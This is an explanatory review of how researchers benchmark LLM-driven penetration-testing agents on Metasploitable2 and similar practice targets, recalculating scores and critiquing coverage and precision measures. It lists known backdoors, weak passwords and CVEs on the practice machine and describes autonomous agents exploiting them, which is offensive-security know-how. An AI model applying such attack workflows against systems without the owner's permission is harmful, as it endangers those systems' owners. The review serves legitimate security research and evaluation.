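# Benchmarking LLM Penetration-Testing Tools on Metasploitable2 and Similar Targets

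## What are these tools, and what are they tested on?

In a penetration test, security professionals attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The work is slow and requires skilled people. Since 2023, research groups have been building tools that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do some or all of it. They usually test these tools on deliberately vulnerable machines, called targets. One of the best known is Metasploitable2, a free practice machine from the security company Rapid7. Researchers score each tool on how many flaws it finds, and sometimes also on the quality of the fixes it proposes and how much it costs to run.

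The field is growing fast. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers, including 2 from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

### Penetration tests and vulnerability scans

Textbooks divide penetration testing in slightly different ways. *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind one of the earliest LLM tools, lists five phases: reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation and post-exploitation, which includes reporting. *Penetration Testing*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, describes most of these phases. Testers first agree on the scope and gather information about the target, such as its software versions and public-facing services. They then scan for possible points of attack, work out which are weak, and try to break in, often by chaining several flaws together.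 Once inside, they document what an intruder could do from there. Finally, they write up the findings with evidence and recommended repairs.

A vulnerability scan does less than a penetration test. The scanner identifies the operating system and main programs on a machine and matches them with a database of known flaws, according to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a standard US government work from 2008. This is quick and easy to automate, but NIST warns that scanners often report flaws that do not exist. They also rate each flaw separately, so they can miss several minor flaws that together are serious. A penetration test is meant to prove that a flaw is real and show what happens when someone exploits it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards, estimates that a scan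 takes seconds to minutes per machine and a penetration test takes days or weeks.

A tool can report a flaw because the target's software version is known to have it, or because there is evidence that the tool exploited it successfully. For example, one of Metasploitable2's web pages shows that the machine runs version 5.2.4 of the programming language PHP. Rapid7's *Metasploitable 2 Exploitability Guide* says it "may be possible" that the machine therefore has two flaws known from old PHP versions, CVE-2012-1823 and CVE-2012-2311. The version number alone shows only that the flaws may be present. If a paper combines version matches and confirmed exploits in one total, the total is hard to interpret.

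The labels in that example are CVE numbers. A CVE number is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which lets people and tools refer to it unambiguously. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Companies act on these scores. Under the payment-card rules, for example, a company passes its external scan only after fixing every vulnerability scored above 3.9 (Young, *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*).

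### What the model does and what the harness does

An LLM only produces text, so to attack a target it needs a harness, the software that executes its commands. The model receives a description of the target and of what has happened so far, and proposes a next step. The harness executes that step, usually from a separate machine with standard security programs installed, and passes the output back to the model. This repeats until the tool reaches its goal or hits a limit on steps or time. *Cochise* (2026), a deliberately minimal harness for researchers, is a fair example. It has a channel for executing commands, a common interface to different models, some handling of the test's state, and logs in a uniform format.

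Real tools add more to the loop. In *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), one LLM module chooses the current stage, a second writes the command, and a third condenses the output, marks it as success or failure and suggests what to do next. LLMs often produce plausible names for attack modules that do not exist, so ordinary software checks each name against a database of 3,253 real ones and corrects any errors. Another ordinary software component logs each step's number, its command and whether it worked, to keep the tool from repeating mistakes.

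Some tools only advise, and a person has to carry out their instructions. PentestGPT, from Deng and colleagues, keeps a tree of completed and remaining tasks, turns the next task into detailed instructions for the person, and processes the output. Patel and Almaiah (2026) point out in *PentestChain* that later tools mostly call the software directly. *Towards Supporting Penetration Testing Education with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six plain chat models as advisers on 15 tasks, with Metasploitable's successor and a second practice machine as targets. A model succeeded at a task if its instructions were precise and led to the expected result.

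How to read a score depends on the type of tool. An adviser's score partly reflects the person using it, who may quietly fix a bad command or misread a good one. Happe and Cito (2025) note in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* that a comparison against PentestGPT includes this human randomness as well as the model's own.

An autonomous tool's score depends partly, and sometimes mostly, on its harness. The tool from Patel and Almaiah chooses its attacks from a fixed table of 41 entries that pairs known services with known attacks. It consults a small language model in nine limited roles, and the model is never essential to a break-in. This may be a sensible way to build a cheap tool, but we learn very little about the language model when the tool gets into a machine. Tests of these tools always measure the whole tool, so a sentence such as "GPT-4 found eight flaws" leaves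 out the harness's contribution to the result.

### Metasploitable2

Rapid7 makes Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made attack software for testers, and people who wanted to try it kept asking for a practice target. In 2010, Rapid7's *Introducing Metasploitable* presented the first version, a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) with the 2008 edition of Ubuntu Linux and a number of vulnerable programs on it. In 2012, Rapid7's *Introducing Metasploitable 2!* called the second version "an even better punching bag for security tools" and stressed that its flaws are mainly in the operating system and network services, whereas other practice machines relied on specially written applications.

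There is a lot wrong with it. The scan in the Rapid7 guide shows 30 open network ports, each a numbered entrance with some program listening behind it, and the guide's verdict is that nearly every one of these services offers a way in from outside. The reasons vary:

- The file-transfer server and the chat server are versions with a backdoor hidden in their code.
- Some services are merely set up badly. The old remote-login services accept anyone, and the file-sharing service offers the entire disk.
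- Passwords are terrible. The main administrator's password is the same as the username, and one of the two databases has no password at all for its most powerful account.
- The web server hosts two teaching applications full of deliberate holes, Mutillidae and Damn Vulnerable Web Application, next to older versions of ordinary web software.

Users can set Mutillidae's security level from 0 to 5 and switch hints on or off. Two teams that both report results "on Metasploitable2" may therefore have tested different targets, unless they kept the default settings or recorded their changes. The guide covers only "many of the security flaws", and the total number is disputed.

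Convenience is probably a large part of why researchers pick Metasploitable2. Rapid7's current documentation, *Metasploitable 2*, recommends it as the easiest way to get a target. It is a free 800 MB download that starts in common virtualisation programs, and the only firm instruction on its SourceForge download page, *This is Metasploitable2 (Linux)* (2012), is never to expose it to an untrusted network. Its successor, Metasploitable3, takes more work because users have to build it themselves, which takes 20 to 40 minutes according to Rapid7's *Test Your Might with the Shiny New Metasploitable3* (2016). Heath Van Horn's university lab text, *Create a Vulnerable Desktop VM*, calls version 2 outdated but still has students install it, partly because it is easier to build.

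It is also easy to reset. An attack can change files on the target or crash a service, which could affect the next attempt. Because the target is a virtual machine, the experimenter can discard the used copy and start a fresh one.

A third advantage is that the Metasploitable2 file stays the same, so anyone can repeat an experiment years later on an identical target. Happe and Cito contrast downloadable machines with commercial training platforms such as HackTheBox, whose operators do not publish build instructions or promise to keep the same software versions.

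Habit is another reason researchers use the machine. Li and colleagues cite its wide adoption and diverse services, and *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on another autonomous tool, calls it well known and mentions two earlier systems tested on it. These are decent reasons, but they don't include similarity to a modern company network.

The abundance of flaws is also a drawback. In earlier work, Happe and Cito used a similar training machine, lin.security, and found that the models kept taking the same simple route through it, so they switched to a set of small machines with one class of vulnerability each. The same problem can arise with Metasploitable2. If nearly every service is a way in, getting in is almost no evidence of a tool's quality, so researchers who use the machine tend to score results service by service or flaw by flaw.

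Researchers compare the tool's findings with a reference list of flaws known to be on the target. Detection coverage is the share of that list that the tool finds. For example, a tool that found 12 of 20 listed flaws would have 60% coverage.

A run is one attempt by a tool on a target, from a fresh start until a stopping rule ends it. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, most researchers average at least a few runs. A baseline is the result that another tool, a conventional scanner or a person gets on the same target. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a score of 60% is impressive or whether any free scanner would have done as well.

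### How researchers usually test

Happe and Cito give the best picture of common practice, having studied the experiments instead of the tools. They started with ten existing surveys, followed the references, and kept English-language papers from 2023 to May 2025 that presented a working LLM prototype and tested it on a documented set of targets. This left 19 papers describing 18 prototypes. They agreed on what to look for, discussed it with two professional penetration testers, and then coded each paper for its targets, measurements and method of analysis.

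All but two of the test set-ups used single machines as targets. The other two used simulated networks of several machines, which are closer to what an intruder in a company would face. Half of the set-ups had 15 tasks or fewer. Five papers used PentestGPT as a baseline, and others used conventional scanners, human testers or their authors' earlier tools.

Every paper reported success as a yes or a no for each task, so a tool that maps every service, picks the right flaw and then gets the last command wrong scores the same as a tool that never found an open port. Only 6 of the 18 prototypes came with any record of the intermediate steps.

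The six that did track progress had no shared definition of a step. Deng and colleagues divided their 13 targets into 182 sub-tasks, which they took from published solutions and had three certified testers check. AutoPenBench, a set of 33 tasks, defines milestones and uses an LLM judge, with human checks, to decide whether the tool has reached them. Cybench, another task set, can give the tool a series of guiding questions. The answers show how far the tool has got, but the questions also help it. Happe and Cito point out that when a milestone names a particular program, a newer model may do the job with that program's replacement and get no credit. They recommend defining a step by its result. Until researchers agree on a definition like that, comparing progress scores from different papers is of little use.

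The survey's sample is small and incomplete. Only one of its 18 prototypes, a tool called PenHeal that also proposes fixes, had Metasploitable2 as its target, so the survey cannot include either of the two earlier systems that *AutoPentest* mentions. The models are also old, and only two of the papers tested a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. I would not use the survey to judge what LLMs can do now, but its account of how people measure them has held up better. A year later, with four times as many papers, He and colleagues still found that yes-or-no success was the dominant measure, and they complain that it cannot separate real skill from a good fit with the test.

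Some newer work improves on the conventional practice of reporting only an overall success rate. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has 346 tasks across 12 vulnerable scenarios and scores each stage separately. Complete pipelines succeeded only 31% of the time, and the stage scores show that the models did worst at deciding what to attack next.

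## Which comparisons have been run on Metasploitable2, and what did they report?

Huang and Zhu's *PenHeal* (July 2024) presents the only tool in Happe and Cito's survey with Metasploitable2 as its target. The tool is meant to find as many flaws as possible on a machine and then recommend cost-effective fixes. It was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, so its scores are out of date. They still matter because later authors quote them (Patel and Almaiah, for instance, repeat the headline gain of 31%) and because the later studies on this target do not score a tool's fixes against those of rival tools.

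### How PenHeal works

PenHeal has two halves. In the first, one model keeps a plan of the attack and picks the next task, a second writes the commands using passages retrieved from two penetration-testing books, and a third condenses the output. Huang and Zhu noticed that the planner tended to exploit the same flaw repeatedly, so after each success PenHeal lists the flaws already found and has the planner continue as if they did not exist.

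The second half deals with repairs. The software looks up each flaw's CVSS score in the US government's vulnerability database, or has a model estimate the score if the flaw has no CVE number. Another model proposes fixes, and another rates them. An ordinary optimisation algorithm then picks the best set of fixes within a budget, with at most one per flaw. GPT-4 handles planning, command writing, advising and rating, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 handles summarising and other routine jobs.

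Huang and Zhu took the ten entries in the reference list from Rapid7's documentation. The entries are classes of flaw more than single flaws. For example, one entry covers weak passwords on three services, and another covers all the "web vulnerabilities" on the main web server. The other eight cover the backdoored file-transfer and chat servers, Telnet, mail, DNS, network file sharing, Samba and PHP.

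Huang and Zhu compared PenHeal with two baselines, PentestGPT and GPT-4 alone. They ran each of the three tools three times and averaged the scores. The testing phase of a run ended when the tool stopped finding anything new. PenHeal needed only the target's address from a person. The baselines needed an operator to pick the useful information out of long answers, make some decisions, and tell the model to move on when it stopped after one flaw or kept repeating a failed attempt. Without this help, the baselines would probably have scored lower.

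### PenHeal's scores and their arithmetic

Huang and Zhu defined four scores:

- Detection coverage = 10 × (flaws found ÷ flaws on the reference list)
- Remediation effectiveness = the average "value" of the recommended fixes
- Remediation cost = the average "cost" of the recommended fixes, so lower is better
- Overall score = (coverage + effectiveness − cost) ÷ 3

GPT-4 rated the value and cost of each fix, and Huang and Zhu intend the first three scores to run from 0 to 10. The first four columns of numbers in the table below are theirs, and the last two are recalculated from the published components.

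| Tool | Coverage | Effectiveness | Cost | Overall, as published | Plain sum, recalculated | Sum ÷ 3, recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PenHeal | 5.67 | 7.6 | 3.33 | 9.87 | 9.94 | 3.31 |
| PentestGPT | 4.33 | 5.74 | 7.13 | 2.87 | 2.94 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 5.07 | 6.13 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

The published overall scores do not match the published formula. With components between 0 and 10, the formula cannot give more than 6.67, yet PenHeal's score is 9.87. Huang and Zhu evidently added and subtracted the components without dividing by three. That calculation reproduces the scores for GPT-4 and for three cut-down versions of PenHeal that they also tested, but the published scores for PenHeal and PentestGPT are 0.07 lower than it gives, a difference that rounding does not explain.

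None of this changes the ranking, but PenHeal missed an average of more than four of the ten entries on the list, so reading its 9.87 as a mark out of ten would wrongly suggest that it was close to perfect.

The abstract's headline gains contain a similar slip. Huang and Zhu report 31% better coverage, 32% more effective fixes and 46% lower cost "compared to baseline models", but the first two figures are comparisons with PentestGPT, while the third matches a comparison with GPT-4. PenHeal's cost of 3.33 is 46% below GPT-4's 6.13 and 53% below PentestGPT's 7.13. If anything, mixing the baselines understates PenHeal's advantage, since its coverage was nearly three times that of GPT-4.

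The percentages also make the experiment look bigger than it was. If the reference list has ten entries, an average of 5.67 over three runs means 17 findings in total, compared with 13 for PentestGPT and 6 for GPT-4. The 31% gain in coverage over PentestGPT would then be four extra findings across three runs.

### A second test of PenHeal

A year later, another team rebuilt PenHeal from its published description and ran it alongside PentestGPT, plain GPT-4 and three other tools (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025, *From Capabilities to Performance*). The first author is a different Huang from PenHeal's. The team divided the work on 14 vulnerable machines into sub-tasks. Of the 204 they list, 22 were on a machine they call Metasploitable, whose services match those of Metasploitable2.

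They report a separate result for that machine on only one task, intercepting Telnet passwords as they cross the network. All six tools failed at it, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the models' inability to react to live traffic.

In one of the paper's tables, plain GPT-4 completed 72.7% of sub-tasks across all the machines, PenHeal 52.1% and PentestGPT 41.2%. That would put plain GPT-4, which came last in the 2024 comparison, ahead of both tools. However, a second table breaks the results into seven task categories, and the simple averages across those are 73.3% for PenHeal, 72.7% for GPT-4 and 68.6% for PentestGPT. The figures for PenHeal and PentestGPT each differ by more than 20 points between the tables, while GPT-4's is the same, and the paper doesn't explain why.

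PenHeal's large lead over plain GPT-4 did not reappear in either set of figures. This is weak evidence against the original result, because most of the machines were different, sub-task completion is a different measure from coverage, and the rebuilt PenHeal may have been worse than the original. Still, it is a reason not to treat the 2024 ranking as settled.

### One model, several harnesses

Li and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether their tool, APT-Agent, could break into a particular service and retrieve a file. They planted a file on Metasploitable2 and chose seven services: file transfer (FTP), SSH, Telnet, the Apache web server, the chat server, the PostgreSQL database and Samba. Each tool got 70 runs, ten per service. APT-Agent was limited to 30 steps per stage. A run succeeded only if the tool retrieved the file.

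The baselines were PentestGPT and Script Kiddie, an autonomous tool from 2023. All the tools used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which makes this the best-controlled comparison of harnesses on this target. Li and colleagues also removed two parts of their own harness to see how much each contributed: the software that corrects invented attack module names and the log of earlier steps.

| Harness around GPT-4o | Successful runs out of 70 | Success rate |
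| --- | --- | --- |
| APT-Agent, complete | 59 | 84.29% |
| APT-Agent without name correction | 50 | 71.43% |
| APT-Agent without the log | 46 | 65.71% |
| APT-Agent without either | 38 | 54.29% |
| Script Kiddie | 34 | 48.57% |
| PentestGPT | 13 | 18.57% |

The counts for the two baselines are calculated from the published rates. With the same model, the share of successful runs ranged from under one fifth to over four fifths.

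PentestGPT's low figure is hard to interpret because the tool only advises. Li and colleagues let the operator copy and paste and give simple prompts based on PentestGPT's answers, but they counted a run as failed if it took more than three interventions. PentestGPT had no successes on Apache, the chat server or Samba. The totals don't show how much of this is due to the intervention limit and how much to the tool.

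The researchers also made the password-guessing services easier to break into by supplying a short word list that contained the correct password. They argue that a long search would test the guessing software and not the agent. That is reasonable, but it means that success on those services shows only that the agent can organise an attack when the correct password is already in the list it was given.

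The strict definition of success, by contrast, lowers APT-Agent's score. APT-Agent succeeded in all ten FTP runs but in only seven each on Apache and the chat server, with the other services in between. In two failed Telnet runs, it opened a session on the target but then could not connect to it. In the one failed SSH run, it got in but then kept repeating commands while looking for the file. If a break-in had been enough, at least 62 of the 70 runs (89%) would have counted.

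Li and colleagues warn against comparing APT-Agent's 84% with PenHeal's 57% coverage. APT-Agent's figure is the share of runs that succeeded, and it may stop as soon as it has the file. PenHeal keeps looking for more flaws, and its figure is the share of listed flaws it found. We therefore can't infer from either tool's result how it would do at the other's task.

### Small models on local computers

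Li and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 3 model in APT-Agent, but dropped both after neither carried out a successful attack. Others have kept using small models, partly to save money and partly because testers do not want to send details of a client's weaknesses to an outside company.

*Let It Hack* (Lewis and Kanta, Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop, May 2026) tested open models against Metasploitable2 on a single desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card. The harness scans the target and then takes the open ports one at a time. For each port, the model receives background material, probes the service and gets up to three attempts to exploit it. Success means root access, which is full administrator control.

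Lewis and Kanta's reference list also has ten entries, but they are not all the same as those on Huang and Zhu's list for PenHeal. Lewis and Kanta began with twelve documented flaws and removed the web server and the remote desktop because their models could not see a screen. They count weak passwords on SSH, MySQL and PostgreSQL as three entries instead of one. They include the old remote-login service and two other entry points that PenHeal's list lacks, and they leave out Telnet, mail, DNS and PHP. A score of four out of ten on one list is therefore not equivalent to the same score on the other.

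The best two models were Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Lewis and Kanta credit each model with exploiting four of the ten flaws. But according to their results table, one of the 32B model's four successes was a Java service flaw that is not one of the ten. In another, the model got into the file system through Samba and uploaded a script, but failed to run it. The 8B version exploited one flaw and the 4B version none. The 14B model took about 10 hours and the 32B model about 47.

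The authors list 16 models and write that they tested 15, of which seven completed the test. They describe problems with five others. Some could not call tools properly, and one was probably too large for the computer's memory. The other four listed models do not appear in the results.

Another weakness was that the automatic scoring could undercount successes. The harness checked for root access by looking for signs of an administrator's command prompt, and it missed two successes that the authors later found by reading the logs. In one of them, the model had mounted the target's disk with root access without opening a command prompt.

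Lewis and Kanta conclude that their models did better than earlier tools, and they compare their score of four out of ten with PentestGPT's published four out of ten. But PentestGPT's score comes from a different set of challenges, so the two are not comparable. In effect, the study has no working baseline, although Lewis and Kanta tried to run some of the earlier tools themselves. They could not replicate the published results of PentestGPT or of Wintermute, a tool for gaining higher privileges on a machine, and a third tool, VulnBot, found one flaw but failed to exploit it.

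### PentestChain: measured and planned results

Patel and Almaiah's PentestChain, from September 2026, also relies on a small local model, but gives it much less to do. The tool always goes through the same ten phases:

1. map the network
2. find open ports
3. identify software versions
4. run scripted checks
5. look up CVEs in four databases
6. scan any web applications
7. choose attacks
8. carry them out
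9. write fixes
10. export a report

When a phase calls for a model, the software tries Qwen2.5 7B on the local computer first, then free cloud services, and finally a fixed rule that always gives some answer.

Patel and Almaiah ran the tool four times on Metasploitable2 and name seven metrics: detection coverage, exploitation success, remediation coverage, how often the tool falls back on fixed rules, running time, tokens (the word fragments a model processes and generates) and cost. For detection coverage, they report raw counts, such as 26 services and 34 CVEs in every run. They give no reference list to compare these counts against, so the coverage can't be expressed as a percentage.

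In its only run with itemised results, PentestChain opened command sessions through five services, while Lewis and Kanta's Qwen3 8B exploited one flaw. PentestChain's model is similar in size to Qwen3 8B. The gap is most likely due to PentestChain's fixed table of attacks, since Lewis and Kanta's models had to work out their own.

Patel and Almaiah disclose how much of their evaluation is unfinished. One of their tables labels each group of results as measured or projected, and they warn readers not to mistake projected results for measured ones.

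| Measured | Planned, with no results yet |
| --- | --- |
| Four runs on Metasploitable2 and six on other targets | Tests on AutoPenBench, part of Cybench and PentestGPT's 182 sub-tasks |
| Services, CVEs, exploits and proposed fixes | PentestGPT and a similar tool, PentestAgent, as baselines on the same targets |
| Time, tokens, money and use of fixed rules | Versions of PentestChain with parts removed, including the attack table |

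The plan is better than most of what researchers have run on Metasploitable2. It calls for at least ten runs of each configuration and reports results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It also separates runs where the model refused from runs where it ran out of steps or the equipment failed. The most useful part would be the version without the attack table, where Patel and Almaiah expect confirmed exploitation to collapse.

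Until those results exist, the paper supports a claim about cost but not about relative skill. Patel and Almaiah accept this in their discussion, where they call cost the settled contribution. Yet they write in the conclusion that PentestChain is "comparable" in effectiveness to tools that use premium models. They did not run any of those tools, on Metasploitable2 or any other target. Their comparison table only lists the models, targets and results that other teams published.

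### When every tool gets in

Some recent authors treat Metasploitable2 as the easy case. *Automation-Exploit* (2026), which describes a tool with several cooperating models, uses it as the "baseline" among eight scenarios. Every action the tool proposed on Metasploitable2 was executable, but its false positive rate, which in this paper measures how often the model made things up, was 50%. On the harder Metasploitable3 the rate was 9.09%. An easier machine is unlikely to cause more errors of this kind, so the difference may come from small counts. For example, one error in two gives 50%, and one in eleven gives 9.09%.

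*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that Metasploitable2 has become too easy. It compared two generations of PentestGPT. The older one ran on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and a person executed its commands without making any decisions. The newer one ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked by itself. The team tested each with and without an extra memory of what it had already explored, and barred all-in-one vulnerability scanners so that the models had to do the searching.

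All four combinations solved Metasploitable2, but the older system never finished either of the other two machines. Lovelace and colleagues therefore use Metasploitable2 only to compare efficiency, such as how many decisions, how much time and how many tokens each version needs to reach the same result.

The perfect record depends on leaving out runs that ended because of a crash, a refusal by the model's provider, or a step limit that cut off a tool still making progress. Some early runs with Claude ended in refusals before Anthropic approved the team for security research. These exclusions make sense for a study of how well the models reason, but a company that wants to know how often a tool will finish the job would have to count those runs.

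PentestGPT's original design failed in 57 of 70 runs in Li and colleagues' tests but solved the same machine in Lovelace and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Lovelace and colleagues used a better model. Their task was also much easier, because any way into the machine counted as success, the tool did not have to retrieve a file, and the operator could run as many commands as the tool proposed.

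## How is detection coverage counted?

We no longer learn much about a tool from whether it can get into Metasploitable2. Detection coverage is meant to be more useful by measuring how many of the machine's flaws the tool finds. But researchers' choices affect both the number of flaws found and the number on the reference list, and those choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival tools.

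### What belongs on the reference list?

The ten entries that Huang and Zhu used for PenHeal differ greatly in size. The "web vulnerabilities" entry covers all 33 flawed pages that Rapid7 lists in the Mutillidae application, while another entry is just an open mail port. An open port is not a flaw in itself, and Rapid7's guide describes no weakness in the mail service. Each of these entries counts for a tenth of the coverage score, as does the FTP backdoor that gives an attacker full control of the machine.

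Large entries also make partial finds hard to score. A tool that gets into PostgreSQL with a weak password but never tries MySQL or SSH has found a third of the weak-password entry. The formula counts only whole entries, so the scorer must give the tool full credit or none.

The list of ten omits some documented flaws. Rapid7's guide describes four of them: remote-login services that accept anyone, a backdoor on port 1524 that gives anyone who connects full control, a program for sharing compilation work (distcc) that runs an attacker's commands, and a remote desktop with a very weak password. Huang and Zhu restricted their list to flaws that a tool can exploit from a terminal, which may explain why they left out the remote desktop. But Rapid7 demonstrates the other three from a command line.

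The guide is also incomplete. For example, it does not yet document how an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine. Happe and Cito cite the guide as evidence that Metasploitable2 contains more classes of attack than Huang and Zhu list, and conclude that this invalidates the coverage figure.

Adding the four missing entry points would bring the list to 14, and splitting the password entry into three would bring it to 16, so lists of 15 or 20 entries are easy to justify. The table below recalculates the published results for lists of these lengths to illustrate how much the length affects coverage. The middle columns assume that no tool found any of the added flaws, and the last column assumes that PenHeal found all of them.

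| Entries on the list | PenHeal (5.67 found) | PentestGPT (4.33 found) | GPT-4 (2 found) | PenHeal, if it also found every added flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 57% | 43% | 20% | 57% |
| 15 | 38% | 29% | 13% | 71% |
| 20 | 28% | 22% | 10% | 78% |

With 20 entries, PenHeal's coverage could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. The published 57% is near the middle of that range only by coincidence.

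A shared list can still be used to rank tools, even if it is incomplete. In the middle columns of the table, PenHeal stays 31% ahead of PentestGPT however long the list gets. Some commercial testers have based their scoring on this idea. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* describes a score relative to a comparison baseline that includes human testers, rather than to an absolute ceiling. The company fixes the reference list and the rules for each version of its benchmark so that scores within a version remain comparable.

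This reply is correct but incomplete, because the ranking can still depend on how the researchers divide the entries. Suppose tool A finds the FTP backdoor and the weak passwords on all three services, while tool B finds the FTP backdoor, the chat-server backdoor and the Samba flaw. On Huang and Zhu's list, B wins by three entries to two. If each weak password had its own entry, A would win by four to three. A shared list is also unfair to a tool that is good at finding flaws not on the list.

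PenHeal's 57% is therefore reasonable evidence that it found more than PentestGPT in that experiment, but it does not show that PenHeal found over half of the flaws on the machine. Researchers can also report a count instead of a percentage. Happe and Cito discuss a simulated Windows network with dozens of possible attack paths and no authoritative list of them. They say an evaluation there can only count the machines and user accounts that a tool takes over. Such a count is harder to interpret than a percentage, but it does not require an authoritative list of attack paths.

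### What counts as a find?

The numerator depends on how much evidence the researchers require. For example, Patel and Almaiah report a separate count for each stage of PentestChain's work. The first four counts below are averages over four runs on Metasploitable2. The last is the number of sessions (working command connections to the target) that they describe in their main account of the results.

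| What the tool reports | Count | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open ports | 26.8 | A program is listening |
| Services | 26 | What kind of program it is, often with a version number |
| CVEs | 34 | Databases link the detected software to a known flaw |
| Exploits "ready" | 11.5 | The tool has an attack that seems to fit |
| Sessions | 2 | The attack worked |

A paper could present any of the last three rows as "vulnerabilities found", and the largest is 17 times the smallest.

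Most of the 34 CVEs are version matches, which PentestChain bases on the text each service uses to identify itself. A match can be wrong because the service displays a false version number or the vulnerable feature is switched off. Linux distributors also often fix a flaw without changing the displayed version number. "Ready" usually means only that the service's text also matched a row in PentestChain's table of attacks. Only a session shows that the flaw was there and that the tool could exploit it.

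Patel and Almaiah's results on other targets show that the number of CVEs can be a poor guide to how exploitable a machine is. A training machine full of vulnerable web applications had an average of 85 CVEs, two and a half times as many as Metasploitable2, but only 3 confirmed exploits, compared with 12 on Metasploitable2. An up-to-date Debian Linux machine had 7 CVEs, and PentestChain did not get into it.

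Even the number of confirmed exploits is uncertain. For Metasploitable2, the main text describes two sessions, through distcc and PostgreSQL. An itemised table for one run lists those two and three more. Another table gives 12 "exploits confirmed", which is more than the average number of exploits that were ready. Patel and Almaiah say they measure success by sessions, but they also recorded between 5 and 23 successful "exploit actions" per run, so the 12 may include several actions against the same service. The cautious figure for a single run is the five itemised sessions.

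Counting CVEs has a different drawback because many serious weaknesses have no CVE number. Leaving a database without a password, for example, is an administrator's mistake that no software update will fix, and it usually has no public identifier. Patel and Almaiah give CVE numbers for only two of the five itemised sessions. A tool that reported only CVEs could therefore miss some of the easiest ways into the machine.

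Requiring confirmed exploitation also has a drawback, because it can leave real flaws out of the count. Happe and Cito point out that some real attacks work only part of the time and can crash the target. PentestChain reported a flaw in the DNS server with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 but did not exploit it. Under a strict rule, PentestChain would get no credit for this finding, even if the flaw is real and a company would want to know about it. The sensible solution is to publish separate counts of suspected and confirmed flaws.

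It is unclear whether Huang and Zhu's coverage score measures the vulnerabilities PenHeal found or the ones it exploited. They define coverage by the vulnerabilities that PenHeal "identified", but the model that compiles the findings labels each of them "Exploited". It is hard to say what it would mean to exploit some entries, such as an open mail port.

### Misleading responses from the target

A tool that tests every suspected flaw can still reach the wrong conclusion, because it relies on what the target sends back. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those responses are false. The study ran five models in the same harness against Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop, with 450 runs arranged in pairs. In one run of each pair, the tool saw the shop's real responses. In the other, software between the tool and the shop altered certain responses,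 but the flaws remained in place and the tool still had at least one way to discover the truth.

A run counted as a success only if the tool obtained evidence of the flaw and reported that the flaw existed, and the record of the run supported that claim. Each percentage below covers 75 runs.

| Flaw | What the altered responses showed | How often | Success with real responses | Success with altered responses |
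| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection (slipping database commands into a form) | A failed login or an empty search | Every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| Reading another customer's basket | The user's own basket, with nothing in it | First two times | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password data inside a login token | A token without that data | First time only | 84.0% | 58.7% |

The tools kept trying SQL injection after responses were altered. In the typical pair, the run with altered responses had 14 more actions after the first affected response than the other run, and 9 more repetitions. In 19 of the 75 runs the tool tried a different approach, but none of these attempts produced the missing evidence. Chen and colleagues also doubled the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs and got similar results. The number of commands a tool executes is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws it finds.

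The false responses about SQL injection never stopped, whereas those about the other two flaws stopped after one or two, so a tool could get a true response by trying again. That difference could explain much of the gap between the flaws, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks.

Metasploitable2 is not designed to deceive, so these failure rates do not apply to it directly, but the three-part test of success still applies. Metasploitable2 is so well known that a model could guess quite a few of its flaws, and a researcher who reads only the final report cannot distinguish a correct guess from a flaw that the tool demonstrated.

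### False positives, duplicates and severity

Coverage does not penalize false positives, which are reports of flaws that do not exist. A tool could get a perfect score by reporting every known flaw. Researchers in many fields therefore use recall and precision together. Recall is the share of real flaws that the tool finds, which equals coverage if the reference list is complete. Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are correct.

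Take a target with 20 listed flaws and two invented tools:

| | Correct reports | False reports | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 12 | 3 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |
| Tool B | 15 | 45 | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% |

Tool B has higher coverage, but someone has to check 60 reports to find the 15 that are real flaws. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.69 for A and 0.38 for B. F1 treats false alarms and missed flaws as equally important, so a hospital worried about a single missed flaw might still prefer B.

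Few tests of these tools report precision. Conde (2026) explains in *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* that most benchmarks have no way to assess it. If a benchmark measures success only by whether the tool retrieved a file or opened a session, nobody checks the tool's other findings.

Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* compared two open-source tools, PentAGI and Strix, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. PentAGI's recall was 17 percentage points higher than Strix's, but its precision was 26 points lower, so which tool ranks first depends on the measure. Pooling findings from several runs can widen the gap between recall and precision, since false reports accumulate along with real ones.

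An incomplete reference list distorts precision as well as coverage, because a real flaw missing from the list counts as a false positive. Of PentestChain's five itemised sessions, the FTP and chat-server backdoors would count on Huang and Zhu's list, and PostgreSQL probably would under weak passwords, but distcc and the backdoor on port 1524 would not. If PostgreSQL counts, PentestChain's precision would be 60%, even though all five attacks worked.

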